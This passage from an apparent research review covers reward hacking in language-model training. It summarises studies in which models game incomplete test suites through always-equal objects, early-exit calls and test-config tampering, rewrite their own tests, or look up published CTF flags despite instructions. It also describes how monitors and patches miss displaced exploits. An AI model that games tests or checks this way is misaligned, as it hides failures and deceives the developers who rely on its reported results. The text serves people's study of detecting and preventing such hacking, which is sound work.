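One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the researchers optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved faster while the cars stuck behind them waited indefinitely. In all five environments the researchers tested, including this one, optimising the proxy pushed the true reward below the reference policy's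 level. They also used their definition to derive a training method that keeps the agent close to the reference policy.

Developers can't apply the definition directly because they can't observe the true reward. They can estimate the true reward with an outside measure that plays no part in the optimisation. If the estimate is good, a policy that does worse than the reference on the true objective should also do worse on the outside measure. In practice, developers can therefore count a substitute as having failed if it rises while the outside measure falls below the reference policy's level by more than a chosen margin. If both scores fall, training has probably just gone badly. For the invoice agent, the rule would apply if the judge's average score rose from 60 to 80 while the share of programs that total unseen invoices correctly fell from 55% to 45%.

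Training can raise the proxy score, here the share of answers the grader accepts, while lowering the share that are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains this by splitting accepted answers into correct ones and hacks. If a grader accepts 70% of answers and a fifth of those are hacks, 56% of all answers are correct. If training raises acceptance to 85% but the hacked share doubles to two-fifths, only 51% are correct. Correctness falls whenever the growing share of hacks removes more correct answers than higher acceptance adds, which can happen at some points in training and not at others.

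In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed such a change when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on medical questions. A cheap judge model scored its answers against a checklist and supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's kept rising, to 72%.

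The gap between the judges proves little, since one may be stricter. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might still change as the model's style changes, so they also checked which checklist items the training judge credited too generously. Those items pointed to template-like shortcuts in the model's answers.

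Whether this run counts as a failure depends on the reference policy. The final model meets the failure rule when compared with the model at step 240, but it may not when compared with the untrained model, since some of the early improvement could remain. Developers should therefore specify the reference in advance, and the version they would otherwise deploy is a sensible choice.

The failure rule doesn't catch a plateau, which *Checking the Checkers* distinguishes from a divergence. The true reward falls in a divergence while the proxy rises, whereas in a plateau it only stalls. A plateau would still refute the hypothesis that clean success will rise. The rule also uses averages, so it can miss cheating that the total exploit rate would show. If honest passes rise from 40 to 45 per 100 attempts and exploits rise from 10 to 35, the agent does better than the reference on the true objective,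 so Laidlaw's definition doesn't count this as reward hacking, even though the agent cheats in 35 attempts.

An outside measure can also lose its independence. If the developers try 20 versions of the judge and keep the one with the best results on unseen invoices, they have started to optimise for those invoices and need a second unseen set for the final test.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Some outside measures, such as human review, are too expensive to use often. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose a cheaper test of whether an output deserves its score. The Evaluator Stress Test changes the output in controlled ways and scores it again:

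1. It makes five versions with a different format but the same meaning, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points. The average drop in score is the format sensitivity.
2. It makes five versions with altered content in the same format. The average drop is the content sensitivity.
3. It divides the format sensitivity by the sum of the two. A result above 0.6 counts as gaming.

Automatic checks reject versions that change the meaning too much. For agents in games and simulations, the test changes features an agent might exploit, such as physics settings, instead of the format.

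In one of the paper's examples, a repetitive answer full of headers got 8.2 out of 10 from the judge model and 5.1 from people. Its format sensitivity was 0.31 and its content sensitivity was −0.12, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. The paper says the ratio always lies between 0 and 1, but a negative content sensitivity can put it outside that range. A good answer with a similar judge score had sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.15, and a ratio of about 0.35.

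Akter and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that get flagged). On 2,156 labelled episodes from games and simulations, precision was 78.4% and recall 81.7%. For language models they give 74.2% and 78.6%, based on 1,200 labelled cases, but their tables for the full set of detectors show 71.7% and 75.2%. The higher pair exactly matches the figures for summaries graded by GPT-4, the best result in their breakdown by task and judge, so the lower pair is probably the better overall estimate.

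About 17% of the language-model cases involved gaming. At the lower figures, the detectors would flag about 180 of 1,000 such outputs, including about 50 false alarms, and would miss about 40 of the 171 real cases. This may be accurate enough to follow a trend, but it is a weak basis for concluding that any particular output involved gaming.

Because the test works by changing the format, it can miss a shift to exploits that don't depend on format. Used alone, it caught 76.4% of format-dependent gaming but only 18.3% of fabricated citations and 11.7% of answers that flattered the user. Suppose a model games the format in 30 of 100 answers, and a fix makes it fabricate citations in 30 answers instead. The number of flagged answers would drop from about 23 to about 5, although the model cheats just as often. A second detector, which tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with human ratings,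 caught 71.4% of the fabricated citations, and the two detectors combined caught 74.6%.

### Failed hypotheses and failed instruments

A disappointing result may mean that the fix failed or that the test was faulty, and a faulty test can also produce an encouraging result. If the developers inspect their detectors only after a disappointing result, they will correct the errors that made the fix look worse and miss those that made it look better. They should run the same checks on the test whatever the result.

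Reviewers can estimate how many exploits a detector misses by planting some. If it finds 36 of 40 planted exploits, its true detection rate for exploits of that kind is probably between 77% and 96%. This doesn't test the detector on exploits nobody has thought of, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the attempts it didn't flag. If they find no exploits in 100 of these, up to about 3% of unflagged attempts could still contain one. Reviewers need the record of the agent's commands as well as the finished program. In the study of escalation channels, a GPT-4o judge received only the submitted code, so it couldn't detect everything the agent did along the way.

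Outside measures can miss errors too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 2.3% of a sample of rewarded attempts in a public NVIDIA dataset were wrong fixes that had passed the tests. The invoice developers could deliberately break a few correct programs, for example by making them round tax wrongly, and check whether the score on unseen invoices drops. If it doesn't, a steady score after the fix is weak evidence of correctness.

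Almost any fix can look good if training stops too early. In Yang's experiment, a test that stopped at step 200 would have shown both judges' scores rising. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that telling models not to cheat delayed and reduced reward hacking in training but didn't prevent it. *SimHack* (2026) found that hacking can start earlier when the model makes more attempts at each problem, and that it started earlier with easy problems first than under many alternatives. If the groups with and without the fix differ in either respect, developers may mistake a delay for a cure. Probing the model directly may give them some warning. In the environment studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only once direct probes also detected signs that the model had learned how the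 evaluator worked and how to exploit it.

Other fields use placebos to catch effects that come from the study itself. *Falsifying Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how, in 1799, John Haygarth tested metal rods that supposedly drew disease out of the body. Wooden copies relieved pain just as well, so the metal wasn't responsible. The invoice developers could add a placebo group, trained with a script that compares only documentation files. If exploitation falls as much in this group as in the group with the real fix, blocking altered tests probably didn't cause the drop.

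### When the expected hacking does not appear

A defence against hacking can't be tested without agents that hack. In the LessWrong post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, Roussel wanted to know whether records of an older agent's behaviour could reveal that a new agent was hacking. Roussel tried to train hacking agents from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on a version of the word game Wordle with 156 possible words. The intended objective was to solve games in few turns. The proxies gave points for green tiles, which mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles, which mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word.

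Roussel used two pass-or-fail tests that resemble the two parts of Laidlaw's definition. A proxy was acceptable if a competent agent scored at least 1.5 times as high on it as a random guesser, and if its correlation with the intended objective was at least 0.30. An agent counted as hacking if it scored higher on the proxy and lower on the intended objective than the model it started from.

Seven training runs produced no agent that met this standard. At first the exploit was hardly worth using, since it added only 0.03 to 0.04 to the proxy score. Roussel then rewarded total points, which favours long games, and made yellow tiles more valuable. An agent that dragged out its games could now earn about 3.3 points, against about 2 for a fast solver. In the sixth run the agent began to play longer games but stopped before training ended. In the seventh, Roussel removed the penalty for moving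 away from the starting model, but there was still no lasting hacking.

If Roussel had been testing a defence in these runs, the result would have been no evidence for or against it. The defence would have seemed perfect because the final agents weren't hacking, but the agents without it weren't hacking either, and the test requires hacking in the comparison group. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar difficulty. The research group tried many variations of reinforcement learning on larger Qwen models but couldn't elicit the hacking it wanted to study.

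Roussel eventually made hacking agents by training the model to imitate a script that collected yellow tiles. One seemed to qualify because its score on the intended objective dropped by 0.051. Roussel then discovered that the agents had been playing different secret words, corrected this, and repeated the training twice. The changes were now −0.002 and +0.002, so Roussel withdrew the result. A later agent did qualify under the corrected test. It solved 64.5% of games, compared with 53.0% for the starting model, but its score on the intended objective fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took longer. A developer using the solve rate as the outside measure would have approved it. Whether slower solutions are a failure depends on how much speed matters, which also needs to be settled beforehand.

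### When another patch is an ad hoc rescue

Suppose the invoice developers block altered tests, the agent starts hard-coding answers, and the developers add a scan for stored totals. The scan may be good engineering, but it is less clear whether they can still claim that their defence works.

The philosopher Karl Popper discussed a similar problem in science. When a prediction fails, scientists can usually save the theory by adding an assumption. Popper accepted this only if the assumption made the theory more testable, and regarded other rescues as ad hoc. In the 1840s, astronomers explained the odd orbit of Uranus by assuming that there was another planet. This wasn't ad hoc, because they could use the assumption to work out where to point their telescopes, and they found Neptune there. It would have been ad hoc to say only that Newton's laws don't quite apply to Uranus, because that would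 have explained the orbit and predicted nothing else.

By this standard, "the defence works, except against hard-coding" is ad hoc. Adding the scan and then testing it only on hard-coded programs that the developers have already found is also ad hoc. They could instead grade every program on newly generated invoices and predict that the total exploit rate on new tasks will fall below 15%. This prediction covers exploits that nobody has seen yet, so it could easily be wrong. If it is right, it supports only the new defence. The claim about the old defence is still refuted, and the developers should record that.

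Blaming the instrument can also be an ad hoc rescue. Roussel's correction wasn't one, because it left the standard for hacking unchanged and required Roussel to give up a result. Lowering a threshold to save a favourite explanation would be an ad hoc rescue. Roussel had hoped that a measure of overlap between old and new behaviour would separate hacking agents from harmless ones, with a cut-off of 0.05. When a clearly improved agent scored 0.03, Roussel kept the cut-off and abandoned the idea.

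Developers can also make a long series of patches, each with a proper prediction, and see each prediction fail. No single patch is ad hoc, but after a few failures the fault probably lies in the score or the task. Setting a limit on the number of patches in advance forces developers to consider this.

### The displacement ratio

The displacement ratio measures how much of the blocked exploitation has reappeared elsewhere. It is the rise in exploitation through open routes divided by the fall in exploitation through the blocked route. In the earlier figures, altered tests fell by 30 attempts and other exploits rose by 25, so the ratio is 25/30, or about 0.83. The ratio is 0 if exploitation through open routes didn't rise and 1 if that rise equalled the fall in the blocked route. If no attempt uses more than one exploit, the total exploit rate falls by the drop in the blocked route times one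 minus the ratio, here 30 × (1 − 25/30) = 5.

This is convenient for comparing fixes, and it is simple to calculate from real counts, but it has several weaknesses:

- It depends on detection. If the agent alters the tests and restores them before anyone looks, the blocked route seems to fall by 30 and nothing else rises, so the ratio is 0.
- It ignores honest work. The ratio is also 0 both when the agent returns to honest repairs and when it simply fails more often.
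- It is unstable when the blocked route was rare. Suppose that in two groups of 100 attempts, the blocked route falls from 5 to 1 and other exploits rise from 10 to 12. The ratio is 0.5, but the uncertainty in the rise alone would allow anything from about −1.7 to 2.7. If the blocked route didn't fall at all, the ratio means nothing.
- It depends on how the developers count attempts with several exploits. If they record only the most obvious one, the ratio can show displacement that never happened.
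- It treats all exploits as equal. Replacing a hard-coded answer with a disabled security check would count as one for one.

The ratio works best as a description, reported next to the total exploit rate and clean success. It is a poor pass mark because a developer could improve it by using a worse detector.

### A failure plan for the invoice agent

The fix is the earlier script that compares the test files. The developers fill in the plan before training starts. The numbers are invented, and another team might reasonably choose others.

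| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Groups | Ten training runs in which the script penalises altered tests and ten in which it only records them, with the same starting model, tasks and length of training |
| Sample | 200 attempts from each run at the end, and 50 at each of four earlier points |
| Precondition | At least 15% of attempts in the unpenalised group alter the tests; otherwise the experiment is inconclusive |
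| What counts as an exploit | Any altered test, hard-coded answer or invented timing, even if the program works |
| Detectors | A log of every file change, 300 unseen invoices, and the developers' own timing of each program |
| Detector check | The detectors find at least 36 of 40 planted examples of each exploit, including restored test files, and flag no more than 2 of 100 honest attempts |
| Closing the route | Refuted if the rate of altered tests is clearly above 2% |
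| Total exploit rate | Refuted if the fall is clearly smaller than 10 points |
| Clean success | Refuted if the rise is clearly smaller than 5 points |
| Score against outside measure | The revised score has failed if recorded passes rise while the share of programs that are both correct and faster falls more than 3 points below the starting model's |
| Displacement ratio | Reported only if altered tests fall by at least 10 points; no pass mark |
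| After a refutation | One more patch, with a new prediction and new tasks; if that also fails, the developers redesign the task or the score |

With more runs, the developers can estimate the difference between the groups more precisely. If the total exploit rate has a standard deviation of about 5 points across runs, ten runs in each group give a 95% interval of about 4.7 points either side of the estimated difference. Five runs in each group widen that to about 7.3 points. Training 20 agents is expensive, and a team that can afford only a few should expect more inconclusive results.

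Suppose the experiment meets the precondition, the detectors pass their check, and the results match the earlier figures for displacement. Altered tests fall from 30% of attempts to zero, so the script blocks that exploit. The total exploit rate falls by 5 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.7, which is entirely below 10 and so refutes the second hypothesis. Clean success stays at 40%, and the interval for its change runs from −4.7 to 4.7, which refutes the third. The developers can keep the script, because it blocks altered tests and takes few resources to run, but they have to withdraw the claim that it makes the agent more honest. They have one patch left.

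## Testing whether exploitation moves when one route is closed

The invoice team's experiment is invented, but researchers ran several real ones in 2026. They closed, penalised or forbade an exploit and then counted what the AI did instead. In one experiment, they kept training the model after closing some exploits, and almost all exploitation moved to those still open. In another, they only changed the model's instructions, and exploitation mostly stopped.

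### Closing two exploits out of three

Mohammad Beigi, Ming Jin and Lifu Huang ran the clearest of these tests for *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight coding model, on competitive programming problems. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed in an incomplete test suite, which was open to three families of exploit:

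- The program returns an object that claims to equal anything, so it matches every expected answer.
- The program calls a command that ends the test run before a test can fail.
- The program adds a configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically, and uses it to change how the tool runs or reports the tests.

A complete test suite measured the intended objective and did not affect the reward. An attempt counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete suite and below 10% on the complete one.

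At first the model mostly worked honestly. Sustained hacking, meaning a hacking rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began around training step 164. Without any intervention, the rate levelled off near 65%. At about step 180, when the rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. Nothing in the prompts indicated that the reward had changed.

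| Reward after step 180 | Hacking |
|---|---|
| Incomplete tests, unchanged | Levels off near 65% |
| Only the false-equality exploit open | 61% through that exploit |
| Only the configuration-file exploit open | 54% through that exploit |
| Only the early-exit exploit open | 49% through that exploit |
| All three exploits closed | Not reported |
| Complete tests | Falls to 3% |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the incomplete ones again | Falls to 3%, then regains 25% in 22 steps |
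| Random numbers | 4–7% |

The figures for the three copies with one open exploit come from 60 steps after the change. In each copy, the open exploit made up 85–91% of all hacks, which implies total hacking rates of about 54% to 72%. Closing two of the three exploits therefore left the total hacking rate roughly where it would have been anyway.

The paper doesn't break down the 65% in the unchanged copy by exploit, but the figures still give a lower limit on the displacement ratio. If each hack used one exploit, the three exploits' rates in that copy added up to at most 65 points. In the other three copies, the open exploits reached 61, 54 and 49 points, for a total of 164, which is at least 99 points more than in the unchanged copy. Each exploit was closed in two copies, so the rates for closed exploits fell by a total of at most 2 × 65 = 130 points. The ratio across the three copies was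 therefore at least 99/130, or about 0.76.

Hacking was already increasing at step 180, so the open exploits would have become somewhat more common even without a fix. This trend can't explain the whole result, because a different exploit came to dominate in each copy, always the one that still earned a reward.

The researchers also asked the model questions about a fixed set of hacked programs. In each of these copies, its explanations of the open exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began to use that exploit more. Developers who ask such questions might therefore detect displacement a little before it appears in the agent's work.

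### Closing every known exploit

Most developers would close all three exploits. Beigi and colleagues did this in one copy while keeping the rest of the incomplete tests, but the only result they give for it is a score from the questions. The score is the share of hacked programs for which the model could judge whether the program was correct, predict whether limited tests would accept it, and explain how the exploit worked. It was 0.74 when they made the copies and 0.73 at the end, so the model still understood the exploits. The score doesn't show whether the model went back to honest work or found a fourth way to pass the incomplete tests.

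Training on the complete tests stopped most of the hacking. The rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the share of programs that passed both suites recovered towards 49%. But the score from the questions ended at 0.71, so the model had retained the exploits even though it had stopped using them. When the researchers restored the original flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps.

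The first time, the model had needed 164 steps, including the time it took to discover the exploits. The faster return mainly means that 80 steps of honest training didn't undo the discovery. If the invoice team fixed its grader and later trained the same agent on another task with the old flaw, the agent might start cheating much sooner than a fresh one would.

In the copy with random rewards, each attempt received a number between 0 and 1 unrelated to its quality. Hacking fell to 4–7% and the score from the questions fell to about 0.15, its level in honest models. This was the only reward that seemed to remove the knowledge as well as the behaviour. But random rewards can also damage a model, which would make it hack less and answer questions badly. Without this copy's rate of honest success, it is hard to know whether the model lost its knowledge of the exploits or its general competence.

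All the copies came from one model size. The researchers also knew the three exploits in advance, so they could be sure that a rewarded exploit remained available to each of the first three copies. A developer who patches a real grader doesn't know whether any exploit remains, so displacement could be less common in practice than it was here. The definition of a hack also leaves out programs that exploit the flawed tests but pass at least 10% of the complete ones.

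### Penalising the exploit that a monitor can see

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found with the smaller model Qwen3-8B that closing just one exploit can move exploitation to another. The task was to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target, using each number once. The model had to return its answer with a copy of the function that tests it, so it could tamper with the test. It could replace the test with one that always passes, remove the check that each number appears only once, or change the problem to an easier one.

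A monitor detected only the first of these. Without intervention, the model used that exploit in most attempts. When the researchers penalised it, the model stopped using it but removed the check on the numbers in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. If the penalised exploit fell from over 50% to zero and the other rose by no more than 26 points, the displacement ratio was at most about 0.5. Even so, developers who relied on this monitor would have seen a hacking rate of zero.

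The comparison is rougher than Beigi's. Each method had only three training runs, and two of the three runs without any intervention collapsed, leaving the model far worse at the task than before training. Ward and colleagues had also trained the model on examples that included some hacks, so it was already removing the check in 1.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning began. A model that had never used the second exploit might have taken longer to find it.

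A simpler version of this shift appeared in a tiny model that answered questions such as what colour a banana is. The flawed reward gave extra points for the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed", and the monitor could detect all of them except "indeed". When the detected words were penalised, the model learned to answer that a banana is indeed yellow.

### How long to keep testing

A model may also return to honest work for a while before it finds another exploit. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. The models could rewrite the function that tested their programs, although the prompt didn't suggest it.

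For about the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained checks that the models' own programs failed, so the attempts earned little. The models then turned to solving the problems. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with commands that print a message and always succeed. This happened in all five training runs of each model. Anyone who had stopped the experiment at step 20 would have concluded that the models had given up cheating.

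In this experiment, the first version of the exploit failed without anyone closing it, which gave the models a similar incentive to try something else. What happened next depended on how much reward they could get from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept working honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to cheating. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could influence each training update. Both models went back to rewriting tests sooner when the limit was lower.

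A test should therefore run well past when honest work seems to have returned, and for longer if the agent still fails many tasks. The figure of twenty-five steps comes from two small models with a very easy exploit, so it isn't a general threshold.

### Turning each loophole into a new rule

Developers rarely stop at one patch. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) automated the patching so that they could study longer series of patches. They built SocioHack, which contains 72 simulated institutions, each with written rules and a scoring system. For 32 of these, they took a real regulation, removed the amendments that had closed its loopholes, and kept those amendments as an answer key. Another 20 have loopholes the researchers planted. The last 20 move the planted loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model can't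 recognise a familiar institution.

The experiment repeats the following loop:

1. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the regulation, the scoring system and the current list of patches. It then writes six plans for getting a high score. The instructions don't ask it to look for loopholes.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list. It works out their effects from rules that the first model can't see, and calculates the plan's score.
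3. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best earlier score, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the first model.
5. The system turns each successful loophole into a written patch, adds it to the list, and starts again.

In one institution, an airline's ticketing rules, the traveller earns a point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. One plan from the trained model was to use "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller books a cheap flight with a connection and leaves at the connecting airport. Under the plan, the traveller would also carry only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final destination, and keep frequent-flyer accounts away from these bookings. Liu and colleagues found that this single plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key.

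After ten rounds, or 60 plans for each institution, the model had found loopholes corresponding to 61.25% of the historical amendments. About 91% of its successful plans matched at least one amendment. But the first successful plan for each institution, which came before the model's own exploits had led to any patches, already matched 44.37% of the amendments on average. At most 17 of the 61 percentage points can therefore be due to displacement, in which the model moves to a new loophole after a patch closes the last one.

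The comparison groups make the effect of patching harder to judge. Each had the same budget of 60 plans.

| Method | Growing list of patches | Training | Historical rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the plans at once | No | No | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompt repeatedly | Yes | No | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

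Comparing the last two rows suggests that training helps the model find more loopholes as patches accumulate, though it helps much less in the invented worlds, where an untrained model that never saw a patch did best. To measure how much the patches contributed, the researchers would also have needed a model trained without patches.

### Penalties and limits on training

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to stop the search for loopholes. In one test, they multiplied the scoring system's existing penalties for bad outcomes, such as 100 points for a suspended social-media account, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many historical amendments the model eventually matched.

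As with the invoice agent, a penalty has no effect on an exploit that doesn't trigger it, such as a plan that profits from a loophole without getting the account suspended. The delay could still help developers who plan to stop training soon.

They also tested four regularisation methods, which restrict training, on three of the historical institutions. These methods make the model's choice of words less random, keep it close to its original behaviour, adjust how varied its outputs are, or periodically reset what it has learned. Without any of them, the model matched 70% of the amendments. The best setting, which made outputs much less random, reduced this to 57%, while the others ranged from 63% to 80%. Each institution had ten amendments, so the best setting matched four fewer out of 30, which might be partly luck. A less random model also tries fewer different plans, so it may find fewer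 good honest ones too.

In a longer experiment, Liu and colleagues continued the loop for 100 rounds in five institutions. The model found 64 distinct loopholes in the drug patent rules and 65 in the airline's rules, but only 12 in the basketball league's salary cap. Many plans avoided the wording of a patch while keeping the same trick. The researchers conclude that patching and loophole-finding don't reach a stable state.

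The final figures are less clear. In the last round, no plan passed in four of the five institutions, and 17% passed in the airline case. With six plans in a round, that is probably one plan out of 30 across all five. The patches may have worked, at least in that round, or they may have become so restrictive that honest plans failed too. A count of the honest plans that the rules still accepted would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

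The evaluation depends heavily on language models, and the researchers checked them against people. Gemini agreed with the human verdict on whether a plan matched an amendment in 93 of 100 cases, though the two people who first labelled the cases agreed with each other in only 83. In three of the seven errors, Gemini counted a plan that complied with the amendment as an exploit. For example, it did this with a plan that removed pre-ticked consent boxes when the amendment banned them. To test whether the trained system was exploiting Gemini's scoring rather than the regulations, the researchers also asked the policy model which of two plans would score higher. It was right only 53.7% of the time. This makes deliberate exploitation of the scoring less likely, but training can reinforce a pattern that the model cannot identify when asked.

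### Telling models not to cheat

Kouremetis changed only the instructions. The tasks were 23 "capture the flag" exercises from past hacking competitions, in which an agent attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string, the flag. People had published solutions online after the competitions ended. Each of 22 models attempted every task once under each of three prompts, with web access and up to 30 minutes per attempt.

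The first prompt had no rule about cheating. The standard prompt asked the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search online for the answer or read the flag from the test system's files. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions in more detail and warned that monitors would fail any model that took them. A language model then read the record of every attempt, a program searched for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Searching for a published solution counted as cheating even if the search found nothing.

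| | No rule | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts included | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Any cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Web cheating | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Infrastructure probing | 15 | 29 | 20 |
| Clean solves | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The middle column has 23 fewer attempts because Kouremetis excluded the run of one model, xAI's Grok 4.20. The paper sometimes gives 17.8% instead of 18.6% for the standard prompt, which is the same 90 cases divided by 506.

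Web cheating fell by 85 attempts with the standard prompt, while probing rose by 14, so the displacement ratio is 14/85, or about 16%. With the severe prompt it is 5/136, or about 4%. Removing Grok 4.20 from the first column as well, to compare the same 21 models, raises the ratio for the standard prompt to between 19% and 26%, depending on how many of the original 15 probing cases were Grok 4.20's.

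These ratios may overstate displacement. Google's two models account for 10 of the 14 additional probing cases with the standard prompt, but their web cheating also rose, from 9 attempts to 19, so the additional probing can't have replaced it. In the other models, probing rose from 13 to 17 while web cheating fell from 152 to 57. The rise in probing was therefore about 4% of the fall in web cheating, before any correction for Grok 4.20.

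With the severe prompt, probing rose from 9% of cheating cases to 47%. Part of this increase comes from a change in which models were still cheating. The models that had searched the web most stopped doing so, which left probing as a larger share of a much smaller total. The number of probing cases rose from 15 to 20, which could easily be due to chance.

Seven models that never probed the infrastructure without a rule did so with the severe prompt. Kouremetis suggests that the prompt may have redirected some cheating, which is possible for individual models. But these seven account for at least seven of the 20 cases, so the other models' total must have fallen from 15 to 13 or fewer. A model that probes in one attempt out of 23 on average also has about a 36% chance of not probing in a given 23 attempts. Even if Kouremetis had repeated the experiment without changing the prompt, some of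 the seven would probably have started probing and some of the other models would probably have stopped.

The same problem affects apparent increases in cheating. In a July blog post, Kouremetis reported that the prompts had backfired in four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from one cheated pass to two with the standard prompt. Grok 4.20 went from three to none and back to three, but the zero came from the run that the revised paper excludes. The revised paper still suggests that such prompts can draw some models' attention to cheating as a strategy. But the attempts were not repeated, and the count for a model that cheats on a third of 23 tasks would vary by roughly four either way by chance. Changes of one to three cheated passes are therefore weak evidence of a backfire.

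### What the prompts achieved

The prompts can't test the hypothesis that a fix closes one targeted route, because both prompts forbade web cheating and probing together. Neither route closed completely. The results support the hypothesis that a fix lowers the total exploit rate much more strongly. The severe prompt reduced cheating by 24.5 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 20 to 29, far more than the 10 points the invoice team required.

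Clean solves rose by 8.3 points, with a rough interval from 3 to 14. This supports an improvement, though it may be smaller than the 5 points the invoice team wanted. Both intervals treat attempts as independent, but attempts by the same model or on the same task aren't entirely independent.

Overall, cheated passes fell from 78 to 11 and clean passes rose from 132 to 174. Some models had evidently looked up answers they could have worked out. Without a rule, no model solved the tasks "diffecient" and "frog-waf" honestly, but with the severe prompt, models solved them cleanly nine times in total. Total passes still fell from 210 to 185, as one would expect if other models had depended on the published solutions.

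The detectors may have missed cheating in some solves counted as clean. They allowed searches for general techniques, so a model could look up the method behind a particular exercise without naming the competition. Kouremetis's severe prompt also listed the actions that would count against models, which could encourage them to disguise cheating in this way.

The severe prompt also delayed some of the cheating. The first cheating action typically came 57% of the way through an attempt with that prompt, compared with 42% when there was no rule. In one attempt, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution and reasoned that it should not read it. It worked for about 80 more messages, failed to solve the task, and then read the solution. As in Wu and Tang's experiment, the model went back to an exploit when honest work wasn't succeeding, so a longer time limit might have produced more cheating under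 the severe prompt.

Changes in the mix of exploits can be misleading even when researchers repeat each attempt. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* tested eight models on nine programming problems with faulty tests, running each combination five times. A written policy that banned both hard-coded answers and edits to the tests reduced hard-coding from 50 cases to 12 and test editing from 35 to 23. Test editing's share of the hacks rose from 41% to 66% because hard-coding fell more sharply. Neither exploit increased, so there was no displacement overall.

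Kouremetis's results probably differ from Beigi's because an instruction not to cheat can cover exploits it doesn't list, whereas Beigi's patches only removed the reward for two particular exploits, and training kept reinforcing whatever still passed the tests. Kouremetis's models had no such training between attempts, so a prompt that works well in a finished model could work less well over thousands of rewarded attempts. These experiments don't show how large the difference would be.

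### What each design can show about cause

Copying a partly trained model, as Beigi and colleagues did, gives the strongest evidence that closing one exploit causes another to increase, because the copies share the same history up to the change and only the reward differs afterwards. Leaving a different exploit open in each copy is especially useful. If the researchers had tested only the copy where false equality remained open, the increase in false equality might have reflected a general preference for that exploit, but the other two copies make this unlikely.

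Another weakness of this design is that every copy inherits the exploits the original model happened to discover, so ten copies of one model are less informative than two copies each of five separately trained models. The results apply most directly to fixes made after cheating has started. A team that closes an exploit before training would have to test that case separately, since its model wouldn't have learned to cheat before the fix.

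SocioHack is better suited to finding weaknesses in a series of patches than to measuring the patches' effects. Each new patch depends on what the model has just done, and the model is also changing through training, so the effects of patching are mixed with those of training. Liu and colleagues could separate them by training a second model for the same number of rounds without patches. They could also give both models the same fixed test at intervals and record the share of plans that use each loophole. They currently count a loophole once, whether the model uses it in one plan or in all of them.

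Kouremetis compared the same models on mostly the same tasks, so differences in ability can't explain the large fall in cheating. The much smaller rise in probing is harder to interpret, because attempts weren't repeated and the prompts forbade two things at once. Comparing four prompts would be more informative: one with no rule, one that forbids only web cheating, one that forbids only probing, and one that forbids both. If probing rose when only web cheating was forbidden, and kept rising over repeated attempts, that would be good evidence of displacement. Removing web access would be a stronger test than any prompt, because an agent can ignore a prompt.

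The invoice team could combine these designs without training all 20 of its agents from the start. It might train five agents until each alters the tests in at least 15% of attempts, then make four copies of each. One copy would continue unchanged, one would lose the reward for altered tests, one would lose the reward for hard-coded answers, and the last would lose both. Every copy could still invent its timings. The team would count all three exploits in every copy with the same detectors, and keep counting for some time after honest work seemed to return.

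If hard-coding rose where only altered tests were closed, and altered tests rose where only hard-coding was closed, the team would know that its agents switch between the two. If invented timings rose only where both were closed, the team would still have to deal with them after fixing the other two exploits together. Five original agents may be too few to detect small changes, but a ratio as high as the one in Beigi's experiment would be hard to miss.

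## Changing the reward or watching the model during training

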